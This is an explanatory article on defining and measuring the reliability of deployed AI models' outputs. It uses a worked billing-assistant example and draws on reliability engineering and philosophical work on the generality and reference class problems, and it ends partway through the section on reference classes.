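# How to define and measure the reliability of a deployed AI model's outputs across deployment settings

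## What it means for a model's outputs to be reliable

The reliability of a deployed AI model is the degree to which people can count on its outputs to be right, or at least acceptable, for their purposes. Engineers usually measure it as a failure rate, the probability that the outcome of a user's next task will not meet the stated requirement. The subject draws on two older fields. Reliability engineering supplies statistics that engineers developed for machines and then for ordinary software. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, supplies a theory that a belief deserves trust when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. In both fields, reliability depends on the system and its surroundings, so the same model can be more reliable in one setting than in another.

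In an invented example, a company runs a billing assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions using their account records and the company's policy documents. Customers make three kinds of request. The assistant fails on 1% of questions about a balance, 6% of disputed charges and 20% of questions about cross-border tax. Household customers mostly ask about their balance, while business customers bring far more disputes and tax questions. The company's test set has equal numbers of each kind of request.

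| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share of household tasks | Share of business tasks | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance question | 1% | 80% | 30% | one third |
| Disputed charge | 6% | 18% | 40% | one third |
| Cross-border tax | 20% | 2% | 30% | one third |
| **Failures over all tasks** | | **2.28%** | **8.7%** | **9%** |

The assistant fails on about one in 44 tasks for household customers and about one in 11 or 12 for business customers, although both groups use the same model with the same instructions on the same day. The test's 9% failure rate is correct for customers who bring the three kinds of task in equal parts, but the company has no such customers. The test result is close to the business figure only by chance. If the test had left out cross-border tax, the assistant would have failed on 3.5% of the questions.

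### The engineering definition

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, gives the standard engineering definition: the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval can be measured in clock time, operating cycles or distance run, provided the engineer states the units. The conditions include the mode of operation, the environment and maintenance. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, quantifies reliability as the probability of performing as required over the interval. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted nearly the same wording for AI, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system.

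Software reliability is described with probability because nobody knows in full which inputs will trigger a fault, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, and nobody knows which inputs users will bring next. This is true even of a fixed, deterministic program, which does not wear out and fails every time it meets an input that triggers a fault. A language model adds chance of its own because it usually picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time.

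A language model also works only when given a task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, therefore measure exposure in tasks. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated pattern of use. The assessor has to decide what counts as one task. A question about an account balance takes one prompt and one reply, but a disputed charge may take several turns, in which case it makes sense to judge the conversation as a whole.

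### The operational profile and the failure rate

Engineers call the pattern of use the operational profile: the probability distribution of the tasks that a given group of users brings to the system. Write $\pi_k$ for the share of tasks that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ for the failure rate on that kind. The failure rate for this group of users is then

$$F(\pi)=\sum_k \pi_k f_k .$$

For household customers the three terms are 0.8%, 1.08% and 0.4%, which add up to 2.28%. For business customers they are 0.3%, 2.4% and 6%, which add up to 8.7%. Zhao sums over single tasks instead of kinds in the simplest case, where a program always gives the same response to the same input. Each task's probability is multiplied by 1 if the system fails on it and by 0 if it does not. Grouping the tasks gives the same answer as long as each $f_k$ is a proper average over the tasks of its kind. The billing example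 assumes that a business customer's tax question is no harder than a household's, which a real company would have to check.

The separate terms show where the failures come from. Cross-border tax accounts for 18% of household failures and 69% of business failures. If the company halved the failure rate on tax questions, the business figure would drop from 8.7% to 5.7%, and the household figure from 2.28% to 2.08%. Software engineers observed the same effect long before language models existed. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of faults, or of hard questions that a model gets wrong, is therefore a poor guide to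 how often users will encounter a failure.

The reliability of real models also depends on the mix of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave four models two sets of reading-comprehension questions, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions at high-school level), and then varied the assumed share of each. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of BoolQ correctly and 55.2% of RACE-H. Weighting these scores by each set's share gives GPT-4o a failure rate of about 13% if one question in ten comes from RACE-H, and about 41% if nine in ten do. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change raises its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%. The mixes were hypothetical rather than measured in use. Something in the test set-up may also have lowered GPT-4o's RACE-H score, since the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same questions.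 Even so, the more a model's performance varies between tasks, the more its reliability depends on which tasks its users give it.

A failure rate concerns the next task only. Someone who relies on the assistant for a month of bookkeeping cares about a whole run of tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from the same profile, the chance that $n$ in a row all succeed is

$$R(n,\pi)=\bigl(1-F(\pi)\bigr)^n .$$

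For 20 tasks this gives $0.9772^{20}$, or 63%, for household customers and $0.913^{20}$, or 16%, for business customers. A difference of about 6 percentage points on one task grows to 47 points over 20. The chance of having no failures falls to one half after 30 household tasks, compared with seven or eight business tasks.

Independence is a strong assumption. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to services that start every task in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next. Even with fresh sessions, failures can cluster. If an outdated policy document causes wrong tax answers for a week, the average failure rate over the year may still be 8.7%, but more of the failures fall in that week, and failure-free runs at other times become more likely than the formula predicts.

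### Accuracy, calibration, safety and security

Benchmark accuracy is the proportion of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, whereas a failure rate is a prediction of how often the model will fail on future users' tasks. Accuracy can estimate reliability if the questions are a fair sample of the intended use and the answer key matches what users require, but many benchmark designers choose hard questions to expose weaknesses.

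A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For example, it should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. A billing assistant that succeeded on 91.3% of business tasks and reported 91.3% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated over those tasks, but it would still fail on 8.7% of them.

Safety concerns harm, so a system that often fails in harmless ways can be safe but unreliable, and one that rarely fails can still be unsafe if those failures are catastrophic. Security concerns attackers, so assessing it starts with describing who might try to break the system and how. An operational profile may cover only ordinary users, such as customers who want their bills explained. These properties interact because a successful attack can also cause failures and harm.

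Some researchers define reliability more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the reliability of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools, into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. They aim to measure all four independently of accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that overall reliability, which they scored without safety, improved only slightly while capability grew rapidly. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers give a practical reason for the broader definition. Two agents can be equally accurate even if one always fails on the same recognizable tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A company could send the first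 agent's problem tasks to a human clerk, but it couldn't do this for the second agent because it wouldn't know which tasks to send.

That is a good reason to measure consistency, but a weaker reason to include it in the definition of "reliable", because an assistant that got every tax question wrong every time would get a perfect score for consistent outcomes on those questions. Rabanser and colleagues present their scheme as a working tool for measurement, not a formal redefinition. Under the engineering definition, reliability depends on whether the task succeeds. Consistency and robustness help explain a failure rate or help people cope with it.

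### Process reliabilism

Philosophers took up reliability to explain what makes a belief justified. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a view known as process reliabilism. He argued that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, produce error much of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. Justification comes in degrees on this view. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because good looks at close range mislead people less often.

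Goldman used "process" to mean roughly what a programmer calls a function, a procedure that turns inputs into outputs. He took a process to be a type, which covers many particular acts of forming a belief. Only a type can produce true beliefs 80% of the time, because a single act produces a belief that is either true or false. It follows that a justified belief can be false, since a reliable process need not be perfect, and that a true belief can be unjustified if an unreliable process happened to produce it. Likewise, the billing assistant can give one correct tax answer without being reliable about tax, or get one balance wrong and still be reliable about balances.

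Goldman added a refinement for processes that take earlier beliefs as inputs, such as reasoning. Good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions, so he required only that such a process produce mostly true outputs when its inputs are true. He called this conditional reliability. An assistant that accurately reports what is in an account record can be conditionally reliable and still give a customer the wrong balance because the record is out of date.

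Engineers and philosophers face the same question because both have to judge a particular case from a general record. The best available guide for a customer deciding whether to act on a model's tax answer is how often answers of that sort, produced in that way, turn out to be right. To use this guide, someone has to define "of that sort" and choose the range of circumstances to count over. Goldman left it vague whether the tendency to produce truth meant the actual long-run frequency or the frequency across realistic possible circumstances. Machine-learning theory stipulates the range. As *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) explains, the theory defines accuracy as the probability of a correct label on a case drawn from a fixed distribution, assumes that the training and test data come from that distribution, and guarantees nothing about cases from anywhere else.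 This distribution serves as the operational profile, but it reflects how someone gathered the data, which may differ from how customers use the product.

The "new evil demon problem" in epistemology is an extreme case of this dependence on surroundings. It concerns people whose experiences are exactly like ours, except that a demon has made all their perceptions of physical objects false. Their perception is unreliable, but they form beliefs just as we do, so it seems harsh to call those beliefs unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) attributes to Sosa and Comesaña, among others, a reply that separates reliability relative to our world from reliability relative to theirs. Philosophers still argue over whether this reply rescues the reliabilist theory of justification. Defining reliability relative to a setting is plainly right for the billing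 assistant, because its failure rate has no value until someone specifies which customers it serves.

The two fields differ on the role of evidence. On Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without any idea that the process behind it is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman's clairvoyant beliefs therefore seem unjustified. Engineers in effect agree with BonJour. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Some philosophers of computing require much the same. Grote and colleagues describe a position called computational reliabilism, on which a user's justification for trusting a model's output depends on validation,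 robustness tests, a history of past use and expert judgment.

### The choices behind a reliability figure

Suppose the company now advertises its assistant as "97.7% reliable". That is the household figure, and readers can't tell from the number alone what any of the five choices behind it were.

A reliability figure depends on how the process is described, which cases are included and what counts as success. The process that failed on 2.28% of tasks was a whole service configuration, made up of the model's weights, the instructions in its system prompt, the sampling settings, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its filters. A different prompt makes a different configuration, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description of a process the generality problem. The 2.28% is also an average over everything that households ask, so the 20% is more useful to a household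 with a question about cross-border tax. Deciding which group of cases to count over is the reference class problem. Finally, Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the matter to a human, but a customer who wanted an answer that evening may count it as a failure.

A further choice is the setting, which includes the users, tasks, inputs, tools and stakes. The household figure does not carry over to business customers, who bring a different mix of tasks and inputs (a case of distribution shift) and may lose far more from a wrong answer. The last choice is the period the figure covers, because the company may replace the model, tax rules may change, and customers may learn to ask for new things. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged, so a new system prompt in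 April can invalidate a figure from March.

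## Deciding which process is being assessed

Anyone who reports a failure rate has to specify which process failed. The billing assistant's 2.28% describes the whole service configuration, but the same replies also came from a language model, and when a customer believed a reply, the belief came from a longer process that included the customer. These descriptions cover different sets of events, so they can have different failure rates. Goldman noticed this difficulty, called the generality problem, in 1979, and philosophers have been trying to solve it ever since. None of their solutions is generally accepted, but people who measure AI systems can learn from the failed ones because they can make some of the same mistakes with test results.

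### One belief, many process types

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, gave the problem its standard form. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, and a reliabilist wants to explain this by the reliability of the process that produced it. But only a type of process has a success rate, and Smith's act belongs to many types. She formed a belief by sight, judged a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, because a window pane is solid. People who try to identify trees behind solid obstructions usually fail. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists have a rule for choosing among such types, their theory doesn't imply whether any particular belief is justified.

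Beliefs based on AI outputs raise the same question. Suppose a household customer asks the assistant whether she owes tax on a purchase from abroad, and she believes its reply that she owes nothing. If the process is "believing what the assistant tells household customers", it fails 2.28% of the time, but if it is "believing what the assistant tells them about cross-border tax", it fails 20% of the time. Nobody knows the failure rate for "believing what a chatbot says". "Believing this reply at 9:14 this morning" happened once, so its failure rate is either 0% or 100%.

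*Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) recounts two ways to go wrong in choosing a process type, both named earlier by Feldman. A type that is too broad lumps together beliefs that deserve different amounts of trust (the no-distinction problem). A type that is too narrow has only one member, so its reliability depends entirely on whether that one belief is true (the single-case problem).

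Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must rest on a general principle, because anyone can pick types case by case to get the verdicts they want. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then looking at the winners to decide which type was suitable. The chosen types must also have success rates that fit how well justified the resulting beliefs are. Finally, the description of the process must not already contain the verdict it is meant to support. A theory with only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, would give plausible results, but only because "adequate" already means that the evidence justifies the belief. A company would break this last condition if it advertised an assistant as 99% reliable "when used properly" and counted use as proper only when the customer got the right answer.

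Conee and Feldman separate the question of which process is being assessed from the question of which situations to count. Two people can agree that the process is "the assistant's replies" and still disagree about whether to count every possible input or only inputs similar to the one at hand. In practice the two questions overlap, because an assessor can describe tax and balance questions as two processes or as one process applied to two groups of cases, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

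### Letting context, evidence or cognition pick the type

Mark Heller thinks it is unreasonable to demand a fixed principle. He argues that people use the word "reliable" every day without confusion because they can tell from context which type the speaker means. Conee and Feldman accept that this sometimes happens. In their example, Jones explains that he can start his old car by rolling it downhill and shifting into gear, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. He then jump-starts it and says that the process he just used is reliable. His listeners know which type he means because he has just listed the options, but most remarks about what people know don't follow such a list. The speaker may also have the wrong type in mind. For example, Jones may call Smith's belief about a bird unjustified because he thinks she identified it from a brief glimpse in bad light, when she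 actually recognized its song.

When a customer mentions that the assistant told her she owes nothing, usually nothing specifies which type of process produced the answer. Her listener may imagine a chatbot answering from memory when the assistant actually looked up the rule. Like Jones, an assessor can state the type, for example "version 14 of the assistant, with the March policy documents, answering household customers". That removes the ambiguity Conee and Feldman complain about, but it doesn't show that the assessor chose a sensible type.

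Juan Comesaña's solution defines the process type as forming a belief on the basis of the evidence the believer actually used. The customer's evidence is that the assistant said so, whether she asked about tax or about her balance, so both beliefs belong to one type, with a failure rate of 2.28% for households. If she has read a notice that one in five cross-border tax answers is wrong, her evidence is different and so is the type. On this view, a company can change the process by changing what its customers know, without changing the model. This seems right if the question is whether the customer was reasonable to believe the answer. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to let the assistant answer tax questions at all, because the 20% failure rate shows up only for customers who have read the notice.

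*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) treats the generality problem as partly a question for experiment. Olsson argued that reliabilists don't need an explicit rule for classifying a process if people mostly agree on how to classify it. He relied on research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others into how people name things. Shown a kitchen chair, people tend to call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. Rosch's explanation is that "chair" is the broadest label that still lets people infer a good deal, such as that the thing has a seat and will hold a person. People can infer almost nothing from "furniture", and "kitchen chair" tells them nothing more than "chair" does.

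Olsson expected people to classify ways of forming beliefs similarly, so that nearly everyone would describe a woman looking at a tree in daylight as seeing a tree. He proposed showing about twenty film clips to two groups, with one judging whether the person in each clip was justified and the other whether she had formed her belief reliably. Close agreement between the groups would support reliabilism. To his knowledge, nobody had run such an experiment. Martin Jönsson later tested how people classify these processes and found that they consistently used plain verbs such as "seeing", "hearing" and "speculating".

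People would probably say the billing customer "asked the assistant" or "got it from the AI", which again groups tax answers with balance answers. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the label is a good guide to reliability, because people have had a lifetime to learn which differences between chairs matter and much less time to learn this about AI products. By Rosch's standard, "a tax answer from the assistant" may be the better label, since people can infer something much more useful from it than from "an answer from the assistant".

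Jack Lyons proposed that two acts belong to the same type if the person follows the same mental steps with the same parameter values. By a parameter, he means a factor that changes how the processing runs, not one that changes only the chance of being right. A customer who just reads and believes follows the same steps for every topic, so Lyons's rule also gives the broad type.

Lyons was writing about human minds, but his distinction between parameters and inputs is useful for software too. The sampling settings and the company's system prompt resemble parameters because they change how the system processes every request, while a question about tax is an input. This gives an assessor a reason to treat a new system prompt as a new process, and a new mix of questions as the same process applied to different cases. The resulting description is close to what engineers mean by a service configuration.

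### How a statistical rule collapses

James Beebe tried to let the success rates themselves settle the matter. His proposal, as Dutant and Olsson set it out, has two steps. All acts of the relevant type must solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. Many types pass this test, including silly ones such as "reading a leaf's shape on a Wednesday", so Beebe added a statistical filter. Write $P(\text{true}\mid T)$ for the probability that an act of type $T$ produces a true belief. A feature $F$ is statistically relevant if

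$$P(\text{true}\mid T \text{ and } F)\neq P(\text{true}\mid T).$$

A type is homogeneous if no feature divides it in this way, and the relevant type for a belief is the broadest homogeneous type that includes the act of forming it. For example, the type includes bright light because light affects how often people identify trees correctly, but it doesn't include the day of the week, which has no effect.

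The filter seems to suit the billing assistant well. "Answering a customer" is not homogeneous because the failure rate differs between the three kinds of request. An assessor following Beebe would divide the requests by kind, then look for further differences within each kind, perhaps between countries or between old and new tax rules.

Dutant and Olsson prove that the dividing goes too far to be useful, because it ends only when the selected type has a success rate of 1 or 0. Suppose that an act produced a true belief and that Beebe's rule selects type $T$ for it. Let $T^+$ be the part of $T$ containing only the acts that produced true beliefs, so $P(\text{true}\mid T^+)=1$. If $P(\text{true}\mid T)$ is less than 1, then membership of $T^+$ is a statistically relevant feature, so $T$ is not homogeneous and the rule could not have selected it. Therefore $P(\text{true}\mid T)=1$. The same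 argument with $T^-$, the acts in $T$ that produced false beliefs, shows that the type selected for any false belief has a success rate of 0. Beebe's first step does not prevent this, because every part of $T$ involves the same problem, procedure and capacities as the whole.

Suppose a model gives 100 cross-border tax answers, and 80 are right. If Beebe's rule selects any process type at all, it assigns each right answer to a process that is always right and each wrong answer to a process that is always wrong, so none of these processes is 80% reliable. A lucky guess then counts as perfectly reliable, and we can't know how reliable a process is without already knowing whether its answer is true.

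An example from Lyons shows the same slide, though the description doesn't mention truth. Someone multiplies two positive whole numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer only if $m+n=mn$, which rearranges to $(m-1)(n-1)=1$, so both numbers must be 2.

| Numbers allowed | Ordered pairs | Pairs answered correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
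| 1 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 only | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Each narrowing changes the success rate, so Beebe's rule selects the last row, where adding always gives the correct product. Lyons concludes that adding is as bad a method for multiplying 2 by 2 as for any other pair of numbers, which is surely correct.

One repair Dutant and Olsson considered is to count a feature only if it moves the success rate across some threshold, such as 90%. But counting only the right tax answers moves the rate from 80% to 100%, so the tax type still splits into right and wrong answers. In general, every true belief still counts as reliably formed and every false one as unreliably formed. Another repair ignores small changes in the rate. This fails because $T^+$ and $T^-$ have success rates of 100% and 0%, and any rate in between is at least 50 points away from one of them.

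A more promising repair comes from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe had drawn on. Salmon excluded features that nobody can identify without looking at the outcome. If the outcome is the color of a ball drawn from an urn, for example, his rule allows us to group every third draw but not every draw of a red ball. This blocks $T^+$ but does not deal with luck. Dutant and Olsson imagine a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is usually right when he happens to be standing among maples, and we can tell that he is standing among them without checking whether his belief is true. The repaired rule may therefore rate his belief as reliably formed. Similarly, an assistant that replied "no tax due" to every question would look excellent among customers who happened to owe none.

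The rule can also select two types of answer at once. Suppose tax answers can be divided only by whether the policy document is current and whether the tax rule has changed this year, and an answer is right whenever the document is current or the tax rule is unchanged. Answers based on current documents are then always right, and so are answers about unchanged tax rules. An answer with both features belongs to two equally good types, and neither type contains the other.

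Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, tried to save the approach by requiring a narrower type to involve a more specific problem, procedure or kind of mind than the broader one. If a process has produced three true beliefs and two false ones, all by the same method applied to the same kind of problem, the three true ones cannot be split off as a narrower type, and the success rate stays at 60%. This stops the collapse, but it seems to ignore surroundings. Seeing in good light and seeing in bad light look like the same method applied to the same problem. Kampa answers that problems are partly defined by their inputs, and that different surroundings supply different inputs.

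In *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Tolly (2019) replied that the new version does no better. On one reading it makes process types far too narrow, and on another it leaves unclear what reliabilism implies about particular beliefs. In the case of the billing assistant, if a different input makes a different problem, then every new wording of a tax question could be a separate problem, and the type shrinks towards a single reply. If only some differences between inputs count, someone still has to answer the original question of which ones do.

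An assessor can cause the same collapse by accident. Suppose an engineer notices that a wrong answer involved an account in an unusual currency, and proposes leaving such accounts out of the figure. The next wrong answer involves a customer who recently moved, so the engineer excludes those customers too. Each exclusion sounds reasonable and is defined without reference to whether the answer was wrong, but the engineer found it by looking at wrong answers. If this continues for long enough, the process left to assess is one that never fails. The assessor can avoid this by choosing the dividing features before seeing the results, or by testing them on new cases.

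### Whether other theories escape the problem

Conee and Feldman concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak" and that process reliabilism looked hopeless. They prefer evidentialism, on which a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Several philosophers have replied that rival theories are no better off. Dutant and Olsson report that Michael Bishop calls the generality problem "everybody's problem".

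Bishop's argument concerns people who believe something because they know they used a highly reliable method. Any plausible theory has to allow that such beliefs can be justified. Suppose the customer has read that the assistant is right 97.7% of the time and believes its tax answer for that reason. Her act still falls under many types, so we need to explain why the 97.7% should support her belief when the 80% for tax answers also applies to it. An evidentialist has to explain this too, because the track record is now her evidence.

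The argument applies only to beliefs that rest on a known track record. It does not show that an evidentialist faces the generality problem when Smith sees a maple, since she needs no statistics about her eyesight. This limitation matters less for AI outputs, because users often cannot check the reasoning behind an answer and have little evidence besides the system's past performance. Anyone who cites a test score as a reason to believe an output therefore faces the generality problem, whatever their theory of justification.

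Conee and Feldman wanted a rule that selects the right type of process for every belief that is definitely justified or unjustified, but an assessor needs less than that. A company deciding whether to offer its assistant to business customers needs one description of the process that suits that decision, fixed and written down in advance so that others can dispute it.

### Computational reliabilism

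Scientists who use computer simulations had already faced the problem of trusting a process that nobody can check. A large simulation takes more steps than a person could follow, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argued that researchers can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy ones most of the time. Unlike Goldman's view, theirs, called computational reliabilism, requires researchers who consider a method reliable to give reasons for thinking so. Those reasons rely on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

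Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves its mathematical model, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. Durán and Formanek cite a study that compared two epidemic simulations, one that represented individual people in Italy and one built from populations linked by travel. Agreement between such different models makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one of them. The other two sources are a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because an expert's judgment can be idiosyncratic.

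For the billing assistant, verification might mean checking that the software retrieves the right customer's record, and validation might mean comparing its replies with answers worked out by billing staff. A robustness check could put the same questions to a different language model, although models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source adds. Their list helps someone judge whether a claim of reliability is well supported, but it does not produce a failure rate.

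Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the view to machine learning. He groups the signs of a reliable algorithm, or "reliability indicators", into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social process by which a research community accepts it. He uses a notorious classifier from 2016 to illustrate that high accuracy is not enough by itself. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to label people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, and Durán treats this as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result did not come from memorizing the photos.

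Durán still judges the classifier unreliable. He argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal from facial traits alone, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. This verdict seems to conflict with his own definition, on which a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time. The generality problem suggests a way to resolve the conflict, which is to distinguish two processes. Wu and Zhang's 95% describes the process of sorting these photos into the two groups they came from. Their announced conclusion was about finding out from a face whether someone is a criminal, a different process about which the test gave little information. An assessor makes a similar mistake by testing a model on tax exam questions and then advertising the result as the reliability of its tax advice.

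### The person who reads the output

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilists assess the reliability of the wrong process. The theory is meant to explain when a person's belief is justified, but a computer's output becomes a belief only after someone reads it, interprets it and decides to accept it, so those steps are part of the process too. Schmidt and Blatt distinguish "computer reliability", which is how often the output is correct, from "human-computer reliability", which is how often the person ends up with a true belief.

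One of their examples is a rescue robot that labels the objects in front of it and displays "door, 100%". A newcomer may take this to mean that there is no reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. Although both see the same display, one person's way of forming beliefs from it may be reliable and the other's unreliable. The robot can also draw a map of radiation for police officers searching, for instance, a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects. Even if it works as intended, an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a room contaminated in some other way is safe.

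Schmidt and Blatt infer that an assessor must specify the readers as well as the system, and that training can make the whole process more reliable. They also argue that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes. Most users cannot do this assessment themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to examine both the technology and the people who operate it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that Durán has since described the process as broader than the algorithm, but they say he does not work out the consequences.

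Their point can be put in numbers. Let $f$ be the service's failure rate and $c$ the probability that a reader catches a wrong answer. If readers never misunderstand a right answer, they end up with a false belief on a share

$$f(1-c)$$

of tasks. Suppose that a business customer's bookkeeper catches half of the assistant's wrong tax answers and none of its other mistakes. The rate of false beliefs about tax is then 10% instead of 20%, which helps the customer as much as halving the assistant's own failures on tax would. Checking can also do damage. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct tax answers, the customer loses a good answer on 8% of tax tasks. A household customer with no bookkeeper may catch nothing, in which case the service's failure rate and the rate of false beliefs are the same.

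A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, measured how well radiologists and AI screen for breast cancer together. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and produced no more false alarms. The 80.5% describes the software and the radiologists working together. A hospital cannot infer from it how many cancers the software would find alone, or how well radiologists with different training would do with it. A screening program can, however, use the comparison to decide whether to replace one way of reading mammograms with the other. The evidence on later outcomes is less firm. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

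### Model, service or service with its reader

Someone assessing the billing assistant can therefore measure the language model, the service configuration, or the service together with the people who read its replies. The best choice depends on the decision the figure is meant to inform.

Measuring the model alone makes sense when a company is choosing between models, or when a developer wants a result that many customers can use. It takes relatively few resources, and the assessor can hold everything else constant. But billing customers never use the model on its own. Even if the model can answer questions about the tax rules correctly, the service may give a wrong answer because it retrieved last year's policy document. The typical sign that an assessor has measured only the model is that the failure rate in use changes when the model has not. For example, complaints may double the day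 after someone edits the system prompt, which is part of the process customers use but was left out of the assessment.

The service configuration is usually the best default for the company that runs it. The company controls the prompt, documents, tools and filters, can record which version produced each reply, and can fix what goes wrong. This configuration is also the right choice when no one reads the output before it takes effect, for instance if the assistant issues refunds by itself. Its weakness is that it leaves out how readers respond to the service. Suppose the company cuts the failure rate on tax from 20% to 12%, and the bookkeeper, impressed, stops checking. False beliefs about tax then rise from 10% to 12% of tax tasks. A company that measures only the service would see better test results alongside an increase in costly mistakes by its customers, or very different outcomes for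 two groups of customers who receive equally good replies.

Including the reader comes closest to measuring what people care about when a human makes the final decision, as in the mammography trial. It also takes the most work, because the assessor has to recruit realistic readers and find out what they came to believe or do. The result holds only for readers like those in the study, and their habits may change as they get used to the system. Including the reader can also make a poor service look reliable. If the company tested its assistant with bookkeepers and advertised the 10% figure for tax to households, that figure would depend on checks that households don't make. The failure rate would double when the product reached customers without bookkeepers, even though the software was the same.

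When it is unclear whether a component belongs in the description, the assessor can vary it and hold the rest fixed, for example by asking the same questions with a different prompt or showing the same replies to different readers. If the rate of bad outcomes changes by more than chance would explain, the assessor needs to name the component. This test uses Beebe's idea of statistical relevance, but the assessor draws up a short list of components beforehand so that nobody can keep narrowing the process until only the successes are left. A company that can't afford to test readers can still publish the service's failure rate if it labels the figure as the rate of wrong replies and makes no claim about how many of them customers will catch.

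## Choosing the cases over which reliability is counted

A company that assesses a single service configuration still has to decide which of its tasks to count. For the household customer who asked about tax on a purchase from abroad, it could use the failure rate for all household tasks, 2.28%, or the rate for tax questions, 20%. Suppose she also opened her account last month, and the assistant fails on 4% of new customers' tasks. All three rates can be correct, but she wants to know how far to trust the one reply she received.

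### Reichenbach's rule

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this difficulty the reference class problem and proposed the rule of using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) illustrate the rule with a doctor whose patient, Eric, has jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and the doctor has no statistics for a narrower group that includes Eric, she should be 80% confident that he has hepatitis. By the same rule, the billing customer should prefer the 20% to the 2.28%, because household tax questions are a subset of household tasks.

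The rule doesn't help her choose between the 20% and the 4%, since some tax questions come from old customers and some new customers ask about other things. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a well-known puzzle of this kind. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten people there are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so the narrowest class contains only him. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% going by the whole crowd, 10% by the Boy Scouts and 33% by the Canadians.

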